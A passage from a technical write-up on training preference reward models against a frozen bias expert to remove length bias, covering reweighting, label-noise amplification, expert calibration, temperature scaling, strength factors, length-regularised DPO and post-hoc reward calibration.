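To test what happens as an expert approaches certainty, He et al. added a marker to SNLI sentences that gave away the correct label in a set share of the training examples. At test time the marker was random. When it gave away 90% of the training labels, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with training without markers. With a frozen expert that was given only the hypothesis, the drop was at most about 5 points. But if the marker gives away every label, an expert that predicts perfectly from it leaves the main model with no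 gradient, and no version of the loss can recover a preference that always coincides with the cue.

### Comparison with reweighting the data

If the expert only changes the weight on each pair, a developer might compute the weights once and skip the combined loss. Clark and colleagues tested this as a baseline, multiplying the ordinary loss on each example by one minus the expert's probability for the correct label. For preference pairs, the resulting gradient weight is

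(1 − σ(Δb)) · (1 − σ(Δr)).

At Δr = 0 this is half the combined weight on every pair, so the pairs have the same relative weights and the same balance holds. The two methods diverge as the main reward learns. The table shows an aligned pair and a conflicting pair, both with an expert confidence of 0.9, as the main reward's margin for the chosen response grows.

| Δr | Combined loss: aligned | Conflicting | Ratio | Fixed reweighting: aligned | Conflicting | Ratio |
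|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 9 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.768 | 20 | 0.027 | 0.242 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.309 | 56 | 0.005 | 0.043 | 9 |

Under fixed reweighting, the expert's factor stays the same throughout training. The rest of the weight shrinks as the main reward gives the chosen response a higher probability, just as it would without an expert. At Δr = 3, that probability is 95%, and the conflicting pair has almost stopped contributing to the gradient. Under the combined loss, the expert's odds of 9 to 1 against the chosen response lower the combined probability to 69%, so training keeps raising the margin.

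The two methods nevertheless have the same optimum. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this for weights equal to one divided by the expert's probability for the observed label. With two outcomes, Clark and colleagues' weights differ from these only by a factor that is the same whichever response won, so the optimum is unchanged. In practice, the methods differ in how training approaches that optimum with limited data and an imperfect network. Inverse weights can also become very large, reaching 100 when the expert gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01, whereas the combined loss never gives a pair a gradient weight above 1.

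Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues test Debiased Focal Loss, which raises one minus the expert's probability to a power, set to 2 in all their experiments. In a two-outcome problem with a calibrated expert at 0.9, aligned pairs would then have a multiplier of 0.01 and conflicting pairs 0.81. Since there are nine aligned pairs for each conflicting one, the conflicting pairs would start with nine times the total weight, pushing the model strongly against the cue. With a power of 1, the two groups would start with equal total weight.

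Neither method was consistently better in their results. On a fact-checking test designed so that shortcuts fail, ordinary training reached 56.5%, Debiased Focal Loss 64.0% and product of experts 66.3%. On a difficult subset of SNLI, with BERT as the main model, Debiased Focal Loss gained 2.5 points and product of experts 1.6. These tasks have more than two labels, so the calculation above does not apply to them exactly.

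Removing every example that the expert gets right is the most extreme form of reweighting, and it works badly. With an expert built on hand-made features, He and colleagues' BERT model reached 84.5% on MNLI with ordinary training, 81.7% under the combined loss and 51.7% after removal. For a length expert, removal would discard every pair in which people chose the longer answer. Only pairs in which they chose the shorter answer would remain, so the main reward would learn to score short answers higher.

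The fixed weights that Wang and colleagues computed for their nine-billion-parameter reward model raised its accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench by 14 points, to 56.6%, and lowered it on Easy pairs by the same amount, to 73.6%. These weights correlated only weakly with the difference in length (about −0.23 for word count). When the researchers instead used weights based on length alone, with a similar spread, the model became more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. The length-based weights also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, much more than the original weights did. This comparison shows that length-based weights can over-correct a reward model of this size, but it does not test the combined loss.

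About 5% of the weights that Wang and colleagues computed were negative. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs with negative weights. A frozen expert can never cause such a swap.

One side effect of their weights probably applies to length experts too. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where a proper answer should score higher than a refusal. On the Easy version of these pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. A length expert would also give such pairs a low weight because the chosen response is much longer, even though length has little to do with why it is better.

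### What happens to mislabelled pairs

The expert gives a high weight to any pair whose label contradicts it. Some of those labels come from people who were not swayed by the cue, but others are mistakes, and the loss cannot distinguish them.

Suppose 5% of labels are flipped at random, and the expert is calibrated on the labels after flipping, with a confidence of 0.9. Let t be the share of pairs in which the intended choice agrees with the expert. The share of pairs in which the label agrees with the expert after flipping is 0.95t + 0.05(1 − t). Setting this to 0.9 gives t ≈ 0.944. The intended choice therefore agrees with the expert in about 944 of 1,000 pairs, and flipping 5% of those creates about 47 false conflicts.

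| Type of pair | Number per 1,000 | Starting weight | Share of total weight | Share in plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | 897 | 0.1 | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Aligned, wrong label | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Conflicting, correct label | 53 | 0.9 | 26.4% | 5.3% |
| Conflicting, wrong label | 47 | 0.9 | 23.6% | 4.7% |

Conflicting pairs now carry half of the starting weight, and about 47% of them are mislabelled. As a result, mislabelled pairs of both kinds together carry about 24% of the starting weight, instead of 5% in plain training.

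The problem grows as the main reward improves, because a mislabelled pair then contradicts both models. If the main reward favours the intended response by one unit in every pair, the mislabelled share rises to about 38% with the combined loss, but only to about 13% in plain training. Fixed reweighting with the same expert is slightly worse than the combined loss, at about 46%.

Most of this amplification comes from the expert's high confidence. With the same 5% of flipped labels and a calibrated expert at 0.7, about 12% of conflicting pairs are mislabelled, and mislabelled pairs carry 7% of the starting weight. With an expert at 0.557, as for length on WebGPT, these figures fall to 6% and 5.1%, so there is almost no amplification. With a calibrated expert at 0.95, every conflicting pair would be mislabelled, and these pairs would carry half the starting weight.

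Five per cent may be too low for some preference data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab to flag labels that looked wrong in five common datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

The two highest figures are hard to accept as error rates. If 48% of binary labels were flipped at random, no model could predict them correctly more than 52% of the time. Cleanlab flags labels that a trained model's predictions contradict, so it also flags close calls and real differences of opinion. Pan and colleagues also treat each response as a separate example with its own label, so the share of labels flagged can't be read directly as the share of pairs flipped.

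Other evidence also suggests that some HH-RLHF labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reports training language models on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, once with the original labels and once after flipping labels that appeared to be incorrect. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On both datasets, the model improved more when trained with the flipped labels, so the flips probably corrected more errors than they introduced.

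Ordinary training copes fairly well with random errors, because no feature of the text predicts them and they partly cancel out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which studies reward models trained on graded preferences, corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench only from 84.3% to 80.4%. A reward model can therefore remain fairly accurate with a quarter of the weight on wrong labels. But those errors were spread across the data, whereas a confident expert causes the weight on wrong labels to be concentrated in the conflicting pairs, which are supposed to teach the main reward to ignore the cue.

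Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, found that this kind of concentration does serious damage in image classification. They tested three methods that, like a product of experts, emphasise examples whose given label contradicts a biased model. As they added more wrong labels, all three came to perform worse than ordinary training. Removing suspicious labels first did not solve the problem. The standard tools for this treat difficulty in learning an example as a sign that its label is wrong, so they also removed many correctly labelled conflicting examples, which are hard to learn too. The image datasets had far stronger biases than the length bias in preference data (in one, only 1% of examples conflicted with the cue), so the damage should be smaller with a weak length expert.

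Ahn and Yun avoid the problem by ignoring the given label when they set the weights. They sample images in proportion to the biased model's uncertainty, then train with a method designed for noisy labels. On the same image dataset with 10% wrong labels, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8%. The idea does not carry over easily to a length expert. Their biased model is uncertain about conflicting images because the usual background is missing. A length expert is equally confident about two pairs with the same difference in length, whichever response people chose, so sampling by uncertainty would mostly select pairs of similar length and would not restore the balance between aligned and conflicting pairs.

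Random flips are also an unfavourable case for the expert. If annotators make mistakes because they skim and pick the longer answer, the errors fall in aligned pairs, where the expert reduces their influence. If all the wrong labels (5% of the total) were of this kind, they would carry under 3% of the starting weight with a calibrated expert at 0.9. The method can therefore amplify or suppress label errors, depending on their source.

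A developer who expects many random errors can soften the weights by mixing in the ordinary loss, as Sanh and colleagues do. With equal parts of each loss and an expert at 0.9, the starting weights become 0.3 for aligned pairs and 0.7 for conflicting ones, and the mislabelled share in the example above falls from 24% to 10%. The aligned pairs then start with almost four times the total weight of the conflicting ones, which restores much of the gradient's push towards the cue. In their experiments, mixing the losses raised accuracy on MNLI by about two points, to 83.3%, but lost about half of the product of experts' gain on pairs where word overlap is misleading.

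## What the main reward converges to, and why the expert must be calibrated

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the main reward's margin converges to the log-odds of people's actual preference minus the expert's margin. Any error in the expert's log-odds therefore ends up in the main reward with the opposite sign.

### The optimum

Label the two responses A and B before anyone chooses, and let Δr and Δb be A's score minus B's. Let p be the true probability that an annotator prefers A. Averaged over annotators, the loss on this pair is

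−p log σ(Δr + Δb) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δr + Δb)).

Its derivative with respect to Δr is σ(Δr + Δb) − p. The loss therefore falls while the combined prediction is below p, rises once it is above p, and has its only minimum where the two are equal. Taking log-odds of both sides gives

Δr = logit(p) − Δb.

The right-hand side is the residual, which is the preference log-odds minus the expert's margin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that expected log loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The derivation applies this result to the combined prediction of the main reward and the expert, so the loss is lowest only when the main reward's margin equals the residual.

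Xiong and colleagues write the same optimum by making the main model's probabilities proportional to the true probabilities divided by the expert's. Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and the expert gives A a probability of 70%. The true odds are 4 to 1 and the expert's are 7 to 3, so the main reward's odds are 12 to 7, a probability of 63%. In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction, 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54.

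### What the result assumes

The formula describes an average over many labels, but most preference pairs have only one label. On a single labelled pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite minimum. The probability p can be learned only from many similar pairs, and a main reward that memorises individual labels will not match the formula.

The network must also be able to produce the required margins. If people's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores r*, and the expert gives each response its own score b, then r = r* − b is an exact solution. For a length expert, the network only has to represent length, which is easy. If the preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, or the expert scores pairs, there may be no exact solution. The best fit then makes the combined model predict the correct total number of wins for each response, though individual predictions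 can be off. This assumes that the network can set each response's score freely. Sun and colleagues point out that existing theory on deep networks for logistic regression does not apply directly to reward models, because one network has to score every prompt and response.

Finally, the result fixes differences and not scores. Because Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on score differences, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls the scores unidentifiable without a further constraint. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so even a constant that differs from prompt to prompt has no effect on the loss, and the most that training can recover is

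r(x, y) = r*(x, y) − b(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) is arbitrary. The difference between two answers to the same question is a residual, but the difference between answers to two separate questions has no such meaning. Even within a prompt, if annotators compared A with B and C with D, the labels do not determine how A ranks against C. That depends on how the network generalises.

### How the expert's error enters the reward

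Suppose longer responses win 65% of the time, and consider pairs in which the two responses are equally good in content. A calibrated length expert gives the longer response a 65% chance of winning, so the residual is zero and the main reward scores both responses equally. If the expert gives it a 90% chance instead, the main margin converges to 0.62 − 2.20 = −1.58, and the main reward alone gives the longer response a 17% chance of winning.

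| Expert's probability for the longer response | Main reward's probability for the longer response |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 65% |
| 55% | 60% |
| 65% (calibrated) | 50% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 90% | 17% |

An underconfident expert leaves part of the length preference in the main reward, and an overconfident one creates a preference for short answers that no annotator expressed. More data would not help, because the main reward converges to −1.58 even with unlimited data.

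### When the main reward reverses a preference

In the last row of the table, the main reward is higher for the response that people choose less often. Xiong and colleagues prove (their Theorem 2) that the main model ranks another label above the truly most likely one if and only if the expert overestimates the most likely label's probability. With two outcomes the proof takes one step, since the main model's odds are the true odds divided by the expert's odds, which gives a result below one when the expert's odds are larger.

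For example, suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and the expert gives A a probability of 80%. The main reward's odds for A are people's odds divided by the expert's, (7/3) / (4/1) = 7/12, so it gives A a probability of about 37% and favours B, although most people prefer A.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the expert is calibrated. If it is, people choose the favoured response in 80% of all pairs that get this prediction. A pair at 70% is below that average, so something other than the cue must count against A, and a reward without the cue should arguably favour B. (Whether that something is content alone depends on further assumptions about how cue and content are related.) But if people choose the favoured response in 70% of all such pairs, the expert is overconfident and the reversal comes from its error.

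Theorem 2 covers both cases, so a drop in accuracy on ordinary test data does not prove that the expert was bad. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) traced most of such a drop, in a product-of-experts model for natural language inference, to examples that the biased model already predicted well. The biased model was right with confidence above 0.8 on 53% of all examples. That pattern fits the theorem, because the true probability must be very high to exceed such a confident expert's. It could also arise if the main model had learned too little from those examples because their gradient weights were small.

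In Theorem 1, Xiong and colleagues show that beyond a certain threshold, a larger calibration error in the expert makes debiasing worse, or at best no better. They define calibration error, for all examples to which the expert gives the same probability, as the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. They measure debiasing by how often the main model picks the label that the features other than the bias would favour. The proof assumes that there are two equally common labels and that the bias and the other features are independent given the label.

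The threshold depends partly on how much the true frequency varies among examples that the expert treats alike. It is also lower when the judgement without the bias is less certain. For example, the table's expert that gave 90% instead of 65% shifts every margin by 1.58 against the longer response. If the content alone would make people choose the longer response 95% of the time, its margin falls from 2.94 to 1.37 and it still ranks first. If the content alone would make them choose it 70% of the time, its margin falls from 0.85 to −0.73 and the ranking reverses. Preference data contain many close judgements, so miscalibration should cause many reversals.

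A threshold on reversals is also too lenient for reward models. Xiong and colleagues consider only which label scores highest, which is what matters in classification. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of score differences, and any calibration error changes that size, even when the ranking stays the same.

### Evidence from text classification

Xiong and colleagues add a calibration stage between fitting the expert and training the main model. They adjust the expert's probabilities to match observed frequencies.

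The paper compares two ways of calibrating the expert. Temperature scaling divides all the expert's logits by one constant. Dirichlet calibration applies a fitted linear transformation to the expert's log-probabilities, so it can correct each label differently. The main model was BERT in every case. One expert, for fact-checking, received the claim without the evidence. Three others were for MNLI: one used counts of shared words, one received only the hypothesis, and one was a BERT model trained on only 2,000 examples, with no specified cue.

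The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, on test sets where the usual shortcuts lead to wrong answers. All columns except "Ordinary training" use the product-of-experts loss.

| Expert | Test set | Ordinary training | Uncalibrated expert | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |
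| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 69.1 |
| Shared words | HANS | 61.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI-Hard, found by a classifier | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI-Hard, found by surface patterns | 72.6 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| BERT on 2,000 examples | HANS | 61.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.7 |

Temperature scaling gives the cleaner test of calibration because it changes the expert's confidence without changing which label it favours. It improved accuracy in all six rows, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points, while the standard deviation across runs was up to 3.4 points. Dirichlet calibration gained up to 3.9 points, but it can also change the expert's predictions. It raised the accuracy of the shared-words expert from 54.8% to 69.9%, so some of the improvement on HANS may come from a more accurate expert rather than from better calibration.

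Results on ordinary MNLI test data match Theorem 2 more distinctively. The shared-words and BERT experts were overconfident. Temperature scaling made them less confident, and the main model's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.9% with the shared-words expert and from 80.7% to 82.1% with the BERT expert. The hypothesis-only expert was underconfident. Scaling made it more confident, and the main model's accuracy fell slightly, from 83.2% to 82.9%.

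Calibration made no consistent difference in image classification. On a set of photographs chosen to fool a standard network, accuracy was 31.8% with the uncalibrated expert, 31.9% after temperature scaling and 30.5% after Dirichlet calibration. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people rarely disagree about what an image shows, so the threshold in Theorem 1 is high. By the same reasoning, calibration should matter more for preference labels, on which people often disagree, but Xiong and colleagues did not test any preference data.

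In question answering, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023, *Think Twice*) similarly found that their trained bias models became nearly certain and harmed the debiasing, so they rescaled the probabilities to a narrower range, which they tuned. They also caution against reading too much into similar test sets. In their experiments, debiasing often reduced a model's reliance on a cue while its accuracy on other datasets fell, which they attribute to different datasets sharing the same biases.

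### Why a fitted expert can be overconfident

A developer would normally fit the expert on the same preference pairs that later train the main reward. This can go wrong in two ways if the expert is flexible.

The first is ordinary overconfidence. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident, but the added confidence is not justified on new examples. In one of their image experiments, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss rose. A developer who picks the most accurate expert may therefore pick an overconfident one.

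The second problem is that the expert can memorise labels. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to the observed choice on every training pair, whichever response is longer. Longer responses again win 65% of the time, the content is uninformative, and the main reward can use only length. The best main reward then gives the longer response about a 58% chance of winning, rather than 50%. Because the expert fits the choices without using length, much of the length preference remains in the main reward. Memorisation therefore causes under-correction, whereas overstating the effect of length causes over-correction.

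Clark and colleagues warn about overfitting because their expert and main model share a training set, but note that a bias-only model is usually too simple for this to matter. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) support them with a proof, in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, that even logistic regression of the correct form is overconfident when it has many features. The overconfidence is proportional to d/n, the number of features divided by the number of examples. In their simulation with 100 features and 2,000 examples, it was visible at every confidence level.

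With one feature and thousands of pairs, this effect is negligible, leaving ordinary sampling error, which is as likely to make the expert underconfident as overconfident. For a rule based only on which response is longer, fitted on 10,000 pairs with WebGPT's 55.7% rate, the estimate is 0.23 log-odds with a standard error of about 0.02. A length regression is much more likely to be miscalibrated because the effect of length is not linear, and collecting more pairs would not fix that.

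To check for this, the developer can group held-out pairs by the expert's probability and compare each group's average prediction with how often people chose the response the expert favoured. Guo and colleagues plot this comparison as a reliability diagram. For a length expert, the check is worth repeating by length difference and by prompt type, since errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

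### Temperature scaling and held-out folds

Temperature scaling replaces Δb with Δb/T. The developer keeps the expert's parameters fixed and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs, using the expert alone. The expert becomes less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when T is below 1. If the expert assigns a 90% probability to people choosing the longer response, but they choose it 65% of the time, it needs a T of about 3.5.

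*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the method as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, which also fits an intercept. Preference pairs don't need an intercept, because swapping A and B has to reverse the sign of the margin. Among Guo and colleagues' image and document classifiers, the largest improvement on CIFAR-100, an image dataset, was a drop in the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. Scaling made no improvement on one set of news articles, where the gap was already 0.85%.

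For a hand-set rule b = α · len(y), dividing by T is the same as replacing α with a value fitted to the data. If the developer has already fitted α by logistic regression on plenty of pairs, temperature scaling will change almost nothing. Because T scales every score by the same factor, it also cannot correct an expert that is right about small length differences and wrong about large ones.

Temperature scaling also cannot undo memorisation. A temperature fitted on held-out pairs calibrates the expert on pairs it has not seen, but the main reward's loss uses the expert's predictions on the training pairs, which still reflect those pairs' labels.

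Held-out folds solve this problem. The developer splits the pairs into, say, five parts, fits an expert on four of them, and uses it to predict the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every pair a prediction from an expert that wasn't trained on its label. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) describes how cross-validation produces such predictions as a by-product. All pairs with the same prompt should go in the same part, or the expert may have been trained on one of the responses in another comparison.

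With folds, each expert trains on less data. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) recommends the same kind of splitting in theory, for a different statistical correction that also depends on a flexible first model. In its preliminary simulations, however, the benefit did not seem to outweigh the harm from smaller training sets, and its main results don't use splitting. A length regression performs almost as well when trained on 80% of the pairs, but it also benefits little from folds. Folds are most useful for neural experts, but a smaller training set can also harm those experts more.

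Held-out predictions can still be miscalibrated. Xiong and colleagues' BERT expert was trained on only 2,000 of the MNLI examples, so it had not seen most of the data used to train the main model. It was still overconfident, with a calibration error of 7.4 on their scale, which temperature scaling reduced to 3.1. A developer with a neural expert should therefore collect held-out predictions and then fit T to them.

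### A strength factor on the expert

Some developers may want to remove only part of the cue's effect, for instance because longer answers are sometimes better. They can multiply the expert's margin by a constant λ, so that the combined logit is Δr + λΔb. The optimum becomes

Δr = logit(p) − λΔb.

Setting λ = 0 gives plain Bradley–Terry training, and λ = 1 gives the full residual. If the expert is calibrated and longer responses win 65% of the time, λ = 0.5 leaves half of the log-odds in the main reward, so it gives the longer response a 58% chance of winning when content is uninformative. Setting λ above 1 over-corrects for the bias.

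Because λ is 1/T, the same number can correct an expert's confidence or deliberately weaken it. The value of λ therefore means little unless the expert is calibrated. For the expert that gives 90% instead of 65%, λ = 0.5 still over-corrects, and the main reward gives the longer response only 38%. It would take λ of about 0.28 to bring that to 50%. It is clearer to calibrate the expert first and then choose λ separately, based on how much of the cue to remove.

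A stronger expert also reverses more preferences, by Theorem 2. Xiong and colleagues raised an expert's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5, which corresponds to lowering λ from about 1.4 to 0.7. The main model's accuracy on ordinary test data rose as the expert became less confident. They did not report accuracy on the misleading test sets at these temperatures, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger expert improves it.

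A developer cannot use held-out preference pairs to choose λ. At the optimum, the main reward compensates for any change in λ, so the combined prediction equals p and the combined loss is the same for every λ. If the developer tests the main reward alone, the loss is lowest at λ = 0, because the cue helps predict people's choices. The developer has to choose λ by judging how much of the cue's effect is legitimate, or by using data in which the cue is known not to matter.

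Learning λ during training runs into the same problem. In one question-answering experiment, Clark and colleagues' learned factor averaged only 0.13. When they added a penalty for uncertain expert predictions, the average rose to 5.16. The penalty largely determined the factor, and they had chosen the penalty's strength using test-set results.

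## Training against the expert compared with subtracting its score afterwards

A developer could train an ordinary reward model and subtract the expert's score from its output instead of training against the expert. If the network can represent the expert and training reaches the lowest possible loss, both procedures produce the same reward. Training against the expert can therefore have an advantage only when at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

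### The argument for equivalence

Let s(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x, y) be the sum of the main reward and the expert. Its margin is Δs = Δr + Δb, so the combined loss becomes

−log σ(Δs),

which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for s. This step only renames a quantity and needs no assumptions.

Now suppose that the network can represent the expert, in the sense that whenever it can learn some reward, it can also learn that reward plus or minus b. Every possible s then corresponds to exactly one possible r, so searching for the best r is the same as searching for the best s. Suppose also that training finds the lowest loss and that the data determine the margins. The best s is then the reward that ordinary training would have produced, and, up to a constant for each prompt,

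r = ordinary reward − b.

Suppose ordinary training gives response A a margin of 1.1 over response B, and A is 300 tokens longer. A length expert that adds 0.002 log-odds per token gives A a margin of 0.6. Subtracting this afterwards leaves 0.5. Training against the expert also leads to a main reward margin of 0.5, because the two margins only have to add up to 1.1.

The argument compares two procedures on the same pairs, so it holds without unlimited data, a calibrated expert or annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, an overconfident length scorer creates the same preference for short answers whether the developer adds its score during training or subtracts it later.

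The same choice arises in image classification when some classes are far more common than others. A developer can add the logarithm of each class's frequency to the network's logits during training, or train normally and subtract it when predicting. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both formulas for a dataset with 6,472 images of the most common snake and five of the rarest, and treats them as interchangeable in practice. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that the version applied afterwards uses the trained network's probabilities directly, so it depends on their being right. Likewise, if an overfitted reward model has margins twice as large as they should be, subtracting a correctly scaled expert removes only half of the length effect.

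Where the equivalence holds, subtraction is more convenient because the developer can try several strengths λ on one trained model, while training against the expert requires a new training run for each. However, with subtraction the expert is still needed after training. A token count takes almost no compute, but a neural expert would have to process every response that the reward model scores.

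### Length-regularised DPO

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of a fixed expert in preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It uses β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how strongly training keeps π close to that copy.

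Park and colleagues begin with a penalty and end with an expert. Let s be the reward that explains people's choices and |y| the number of tokens in a response. Ordinary reinforcement learning would maximise s while keeping π close to π_ref. They subtract α|y| from s, which changes the best policy to

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((s(x, y) − α|y|) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives

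s(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin. If Δr is the margin of DPO's own reward, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(Δr + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)).

The added term is the margin of a length expert, b = α|y|, with α set by hand. It has a positive sign in the training loss because the penalty on the final policy is negative, and the equivalence requires the two signs to be opposite.

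Park and colleagues interpret the term as an extra learning rate for each pair, which is lower when people chose the longer answer and higher when they chose the shorter one. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so Δr is zero and the weights depend only on the expert. With α = 0.01, a difference of 100 tokens gives Δb = 1. The pair's weight is then 0.27 if people chose the longer answer and 0.73 if they chose the shorter one, compared with 0.5 without the expert. Park and colleagues also describe the adjustment as proportional to the length difference, but this is roughly true only when the difference is small. When people chose the longer answer, the weight is 0.12 at 200 tokens and 0.02 at 400. Unlike a fixed learning rate, the weight also changes as Δr grows.

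Their main experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on the HH dialogue and TL;DR summarisation datasets. Chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. Ordinary DPO nevertheless produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With α = 0.01 on HH and 0.05 on TL;DR, answers were only a little longer than the starting model's.

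They chose α by trying several values rather than fitting it to the preferences. The published lengths allow a rough estimate of what a fit would have given. When the length effect is small, the fitted slope is about twice the average gap between chosen and rejected lengths, divided by the average squared length difference within a pair. If the two lengths in a pair are unrelated, this gives about 0.0007 per token for HH and 0.014 for TL;DR. The values of α above are about 14 times as large for HH and 3.5 times as large for TL;DR. Lengths within a pair are probably correlated, which would raise the fitted slopes, but even a correlation of 0.5 would only double them. By the standard of the previous section, the HH expert is badly overconfident.

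Their measurements on HH fit this. On responses from the dataset, DPO's reward had little or no correlation with length, and a negative correlation when α was large. But on answers the trained models wrote, length still explained 30–46% of the variation in reward. An expert that overstates annotators' preference for length may therefore help control a model that writes much longer answers than the annotators saw, though it does so by over-correcting on ordinary answers.

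GPT-4 then compared 256 answers from each model with the dataset's chosen responses. At the same β, the length term raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. At matched length, the regularised models did better by close to 20% on HH and close to 15% on TL;DR. That comparison pairs regularised models at a low β with ordinary models at β = 0.5, so the regularised models had also moved further from the starting model, and the gain does not come from the expert alone. The length term seems to let DPO learn more from the preferences without producing longer answers.

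In a smaller check with Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, the length term made almost no difference. The score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was 6.50 with the term and 6.48 without it, and average length fell from 276 to 269 tokens.

Park and colleagues did not test applying the penalty after ordinary DPO training. Subtracting α|y| from DPO's reward is easy when ranking finished answers, but generating text from the corrected model would require multiplying the probability of each whole answer by exp(−α|y| / β) and renormalising over all possible answers. For DPO, putting the expert in the training loss is much easier.

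### Length penalties and post-hoc calibration

An ordinary reward model outputs a score, so subtracting a bias term from it is simple. The usual length penalty subtracts a constant times the response's length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares this penalty with a correction estimated from the reward model's own scores.

Their method assumes that each score is the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on length. It estimates the average score at each length from a large set of scored responses, using a local regression, which fits a separate weighted line around each point and so can follow a curve. It then subtracts the average for each response's length from that response's score. The method needs no preference labels or further training, and it took 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses.

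Huang and colleagues tested 33 Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench. The table shows the average absolute correlation between reward and length.

| Correction | Average absolute correlation with length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.293 |
| Penalty of 0.001 per character | 0.209 |
| Local regression | 0.023 |
| Penalty, then local regression | 0.023 |

The penalty followed by local regression raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points. Four of the 33 models got worse, by about one point at most. Choosing DPO training pairs with the corrected rewards instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B. That measure itself adjusts for length, so it suits a correction of this kind.

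The fixed penalty did worse at removing the correlation because one constant cannot suit every reward model. Some models score on a wider scale than others, and some already scored short answers higher, so a penalty made their bias worse. Huang and colleagues also measured how much a reward model's rating of a chatbot changes when the chatbot is prompted to give brief or detailed answers. For Eurus-RM-7b, this measure was 37.8% with the penalty and 11.8% with local regression.

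Local regression avoids the problem of scale because it estimates the bias in the reward model's own units. But it assumes that the average underlying reward is the same for responses of all lengths. If longer answers are better on average, the method removes that difference as well.

These results do not test the equivalence, because the methods subtract different quantities. A bias expert fitted to preferences describes how well length alone predicts choices, while local regression describes how much length contributes to the score after the reward model has learned about content. Suppose length adds 0.5 log-odds to the longer response in every pair, while content adds 2 in half of the pairs and subtracts 2 in the other half. Ordinary training converges to margins of 2.5 and −1.5, which average 0.5. But the longer response wins 92% of the pairs in the first group and 18% in the second,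 about 55% overall, so a calibrated length expert has a margin of only 0.21.

In this example, local regression would remove the full 0.5, while training against the calibrated expert would remove 0.21 and leave 0.29 in the main reward. As shown earlier, the expert cancels the pull towards length before the main reward has learned anything. Once the main reward has learned about content, length explains more of what remains, and training begins to reward length again. A developer who wants no correlation with length in the final score should therefore measure that correlation after training, even with a calibrated expert.

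### Where the two procedures differ

In a linear model, training against the expert is the same as ordinary training from a different starting point. If both the main reward and the ordinary reward start at zero, the sum s starts at the expert's score b when training against the expert, and at zero in ordinary training. The gradient depends only on s, so both runs update s by the same rule. If the loss has a single minimum, both runs approach it, but stopping early gives different rewards.

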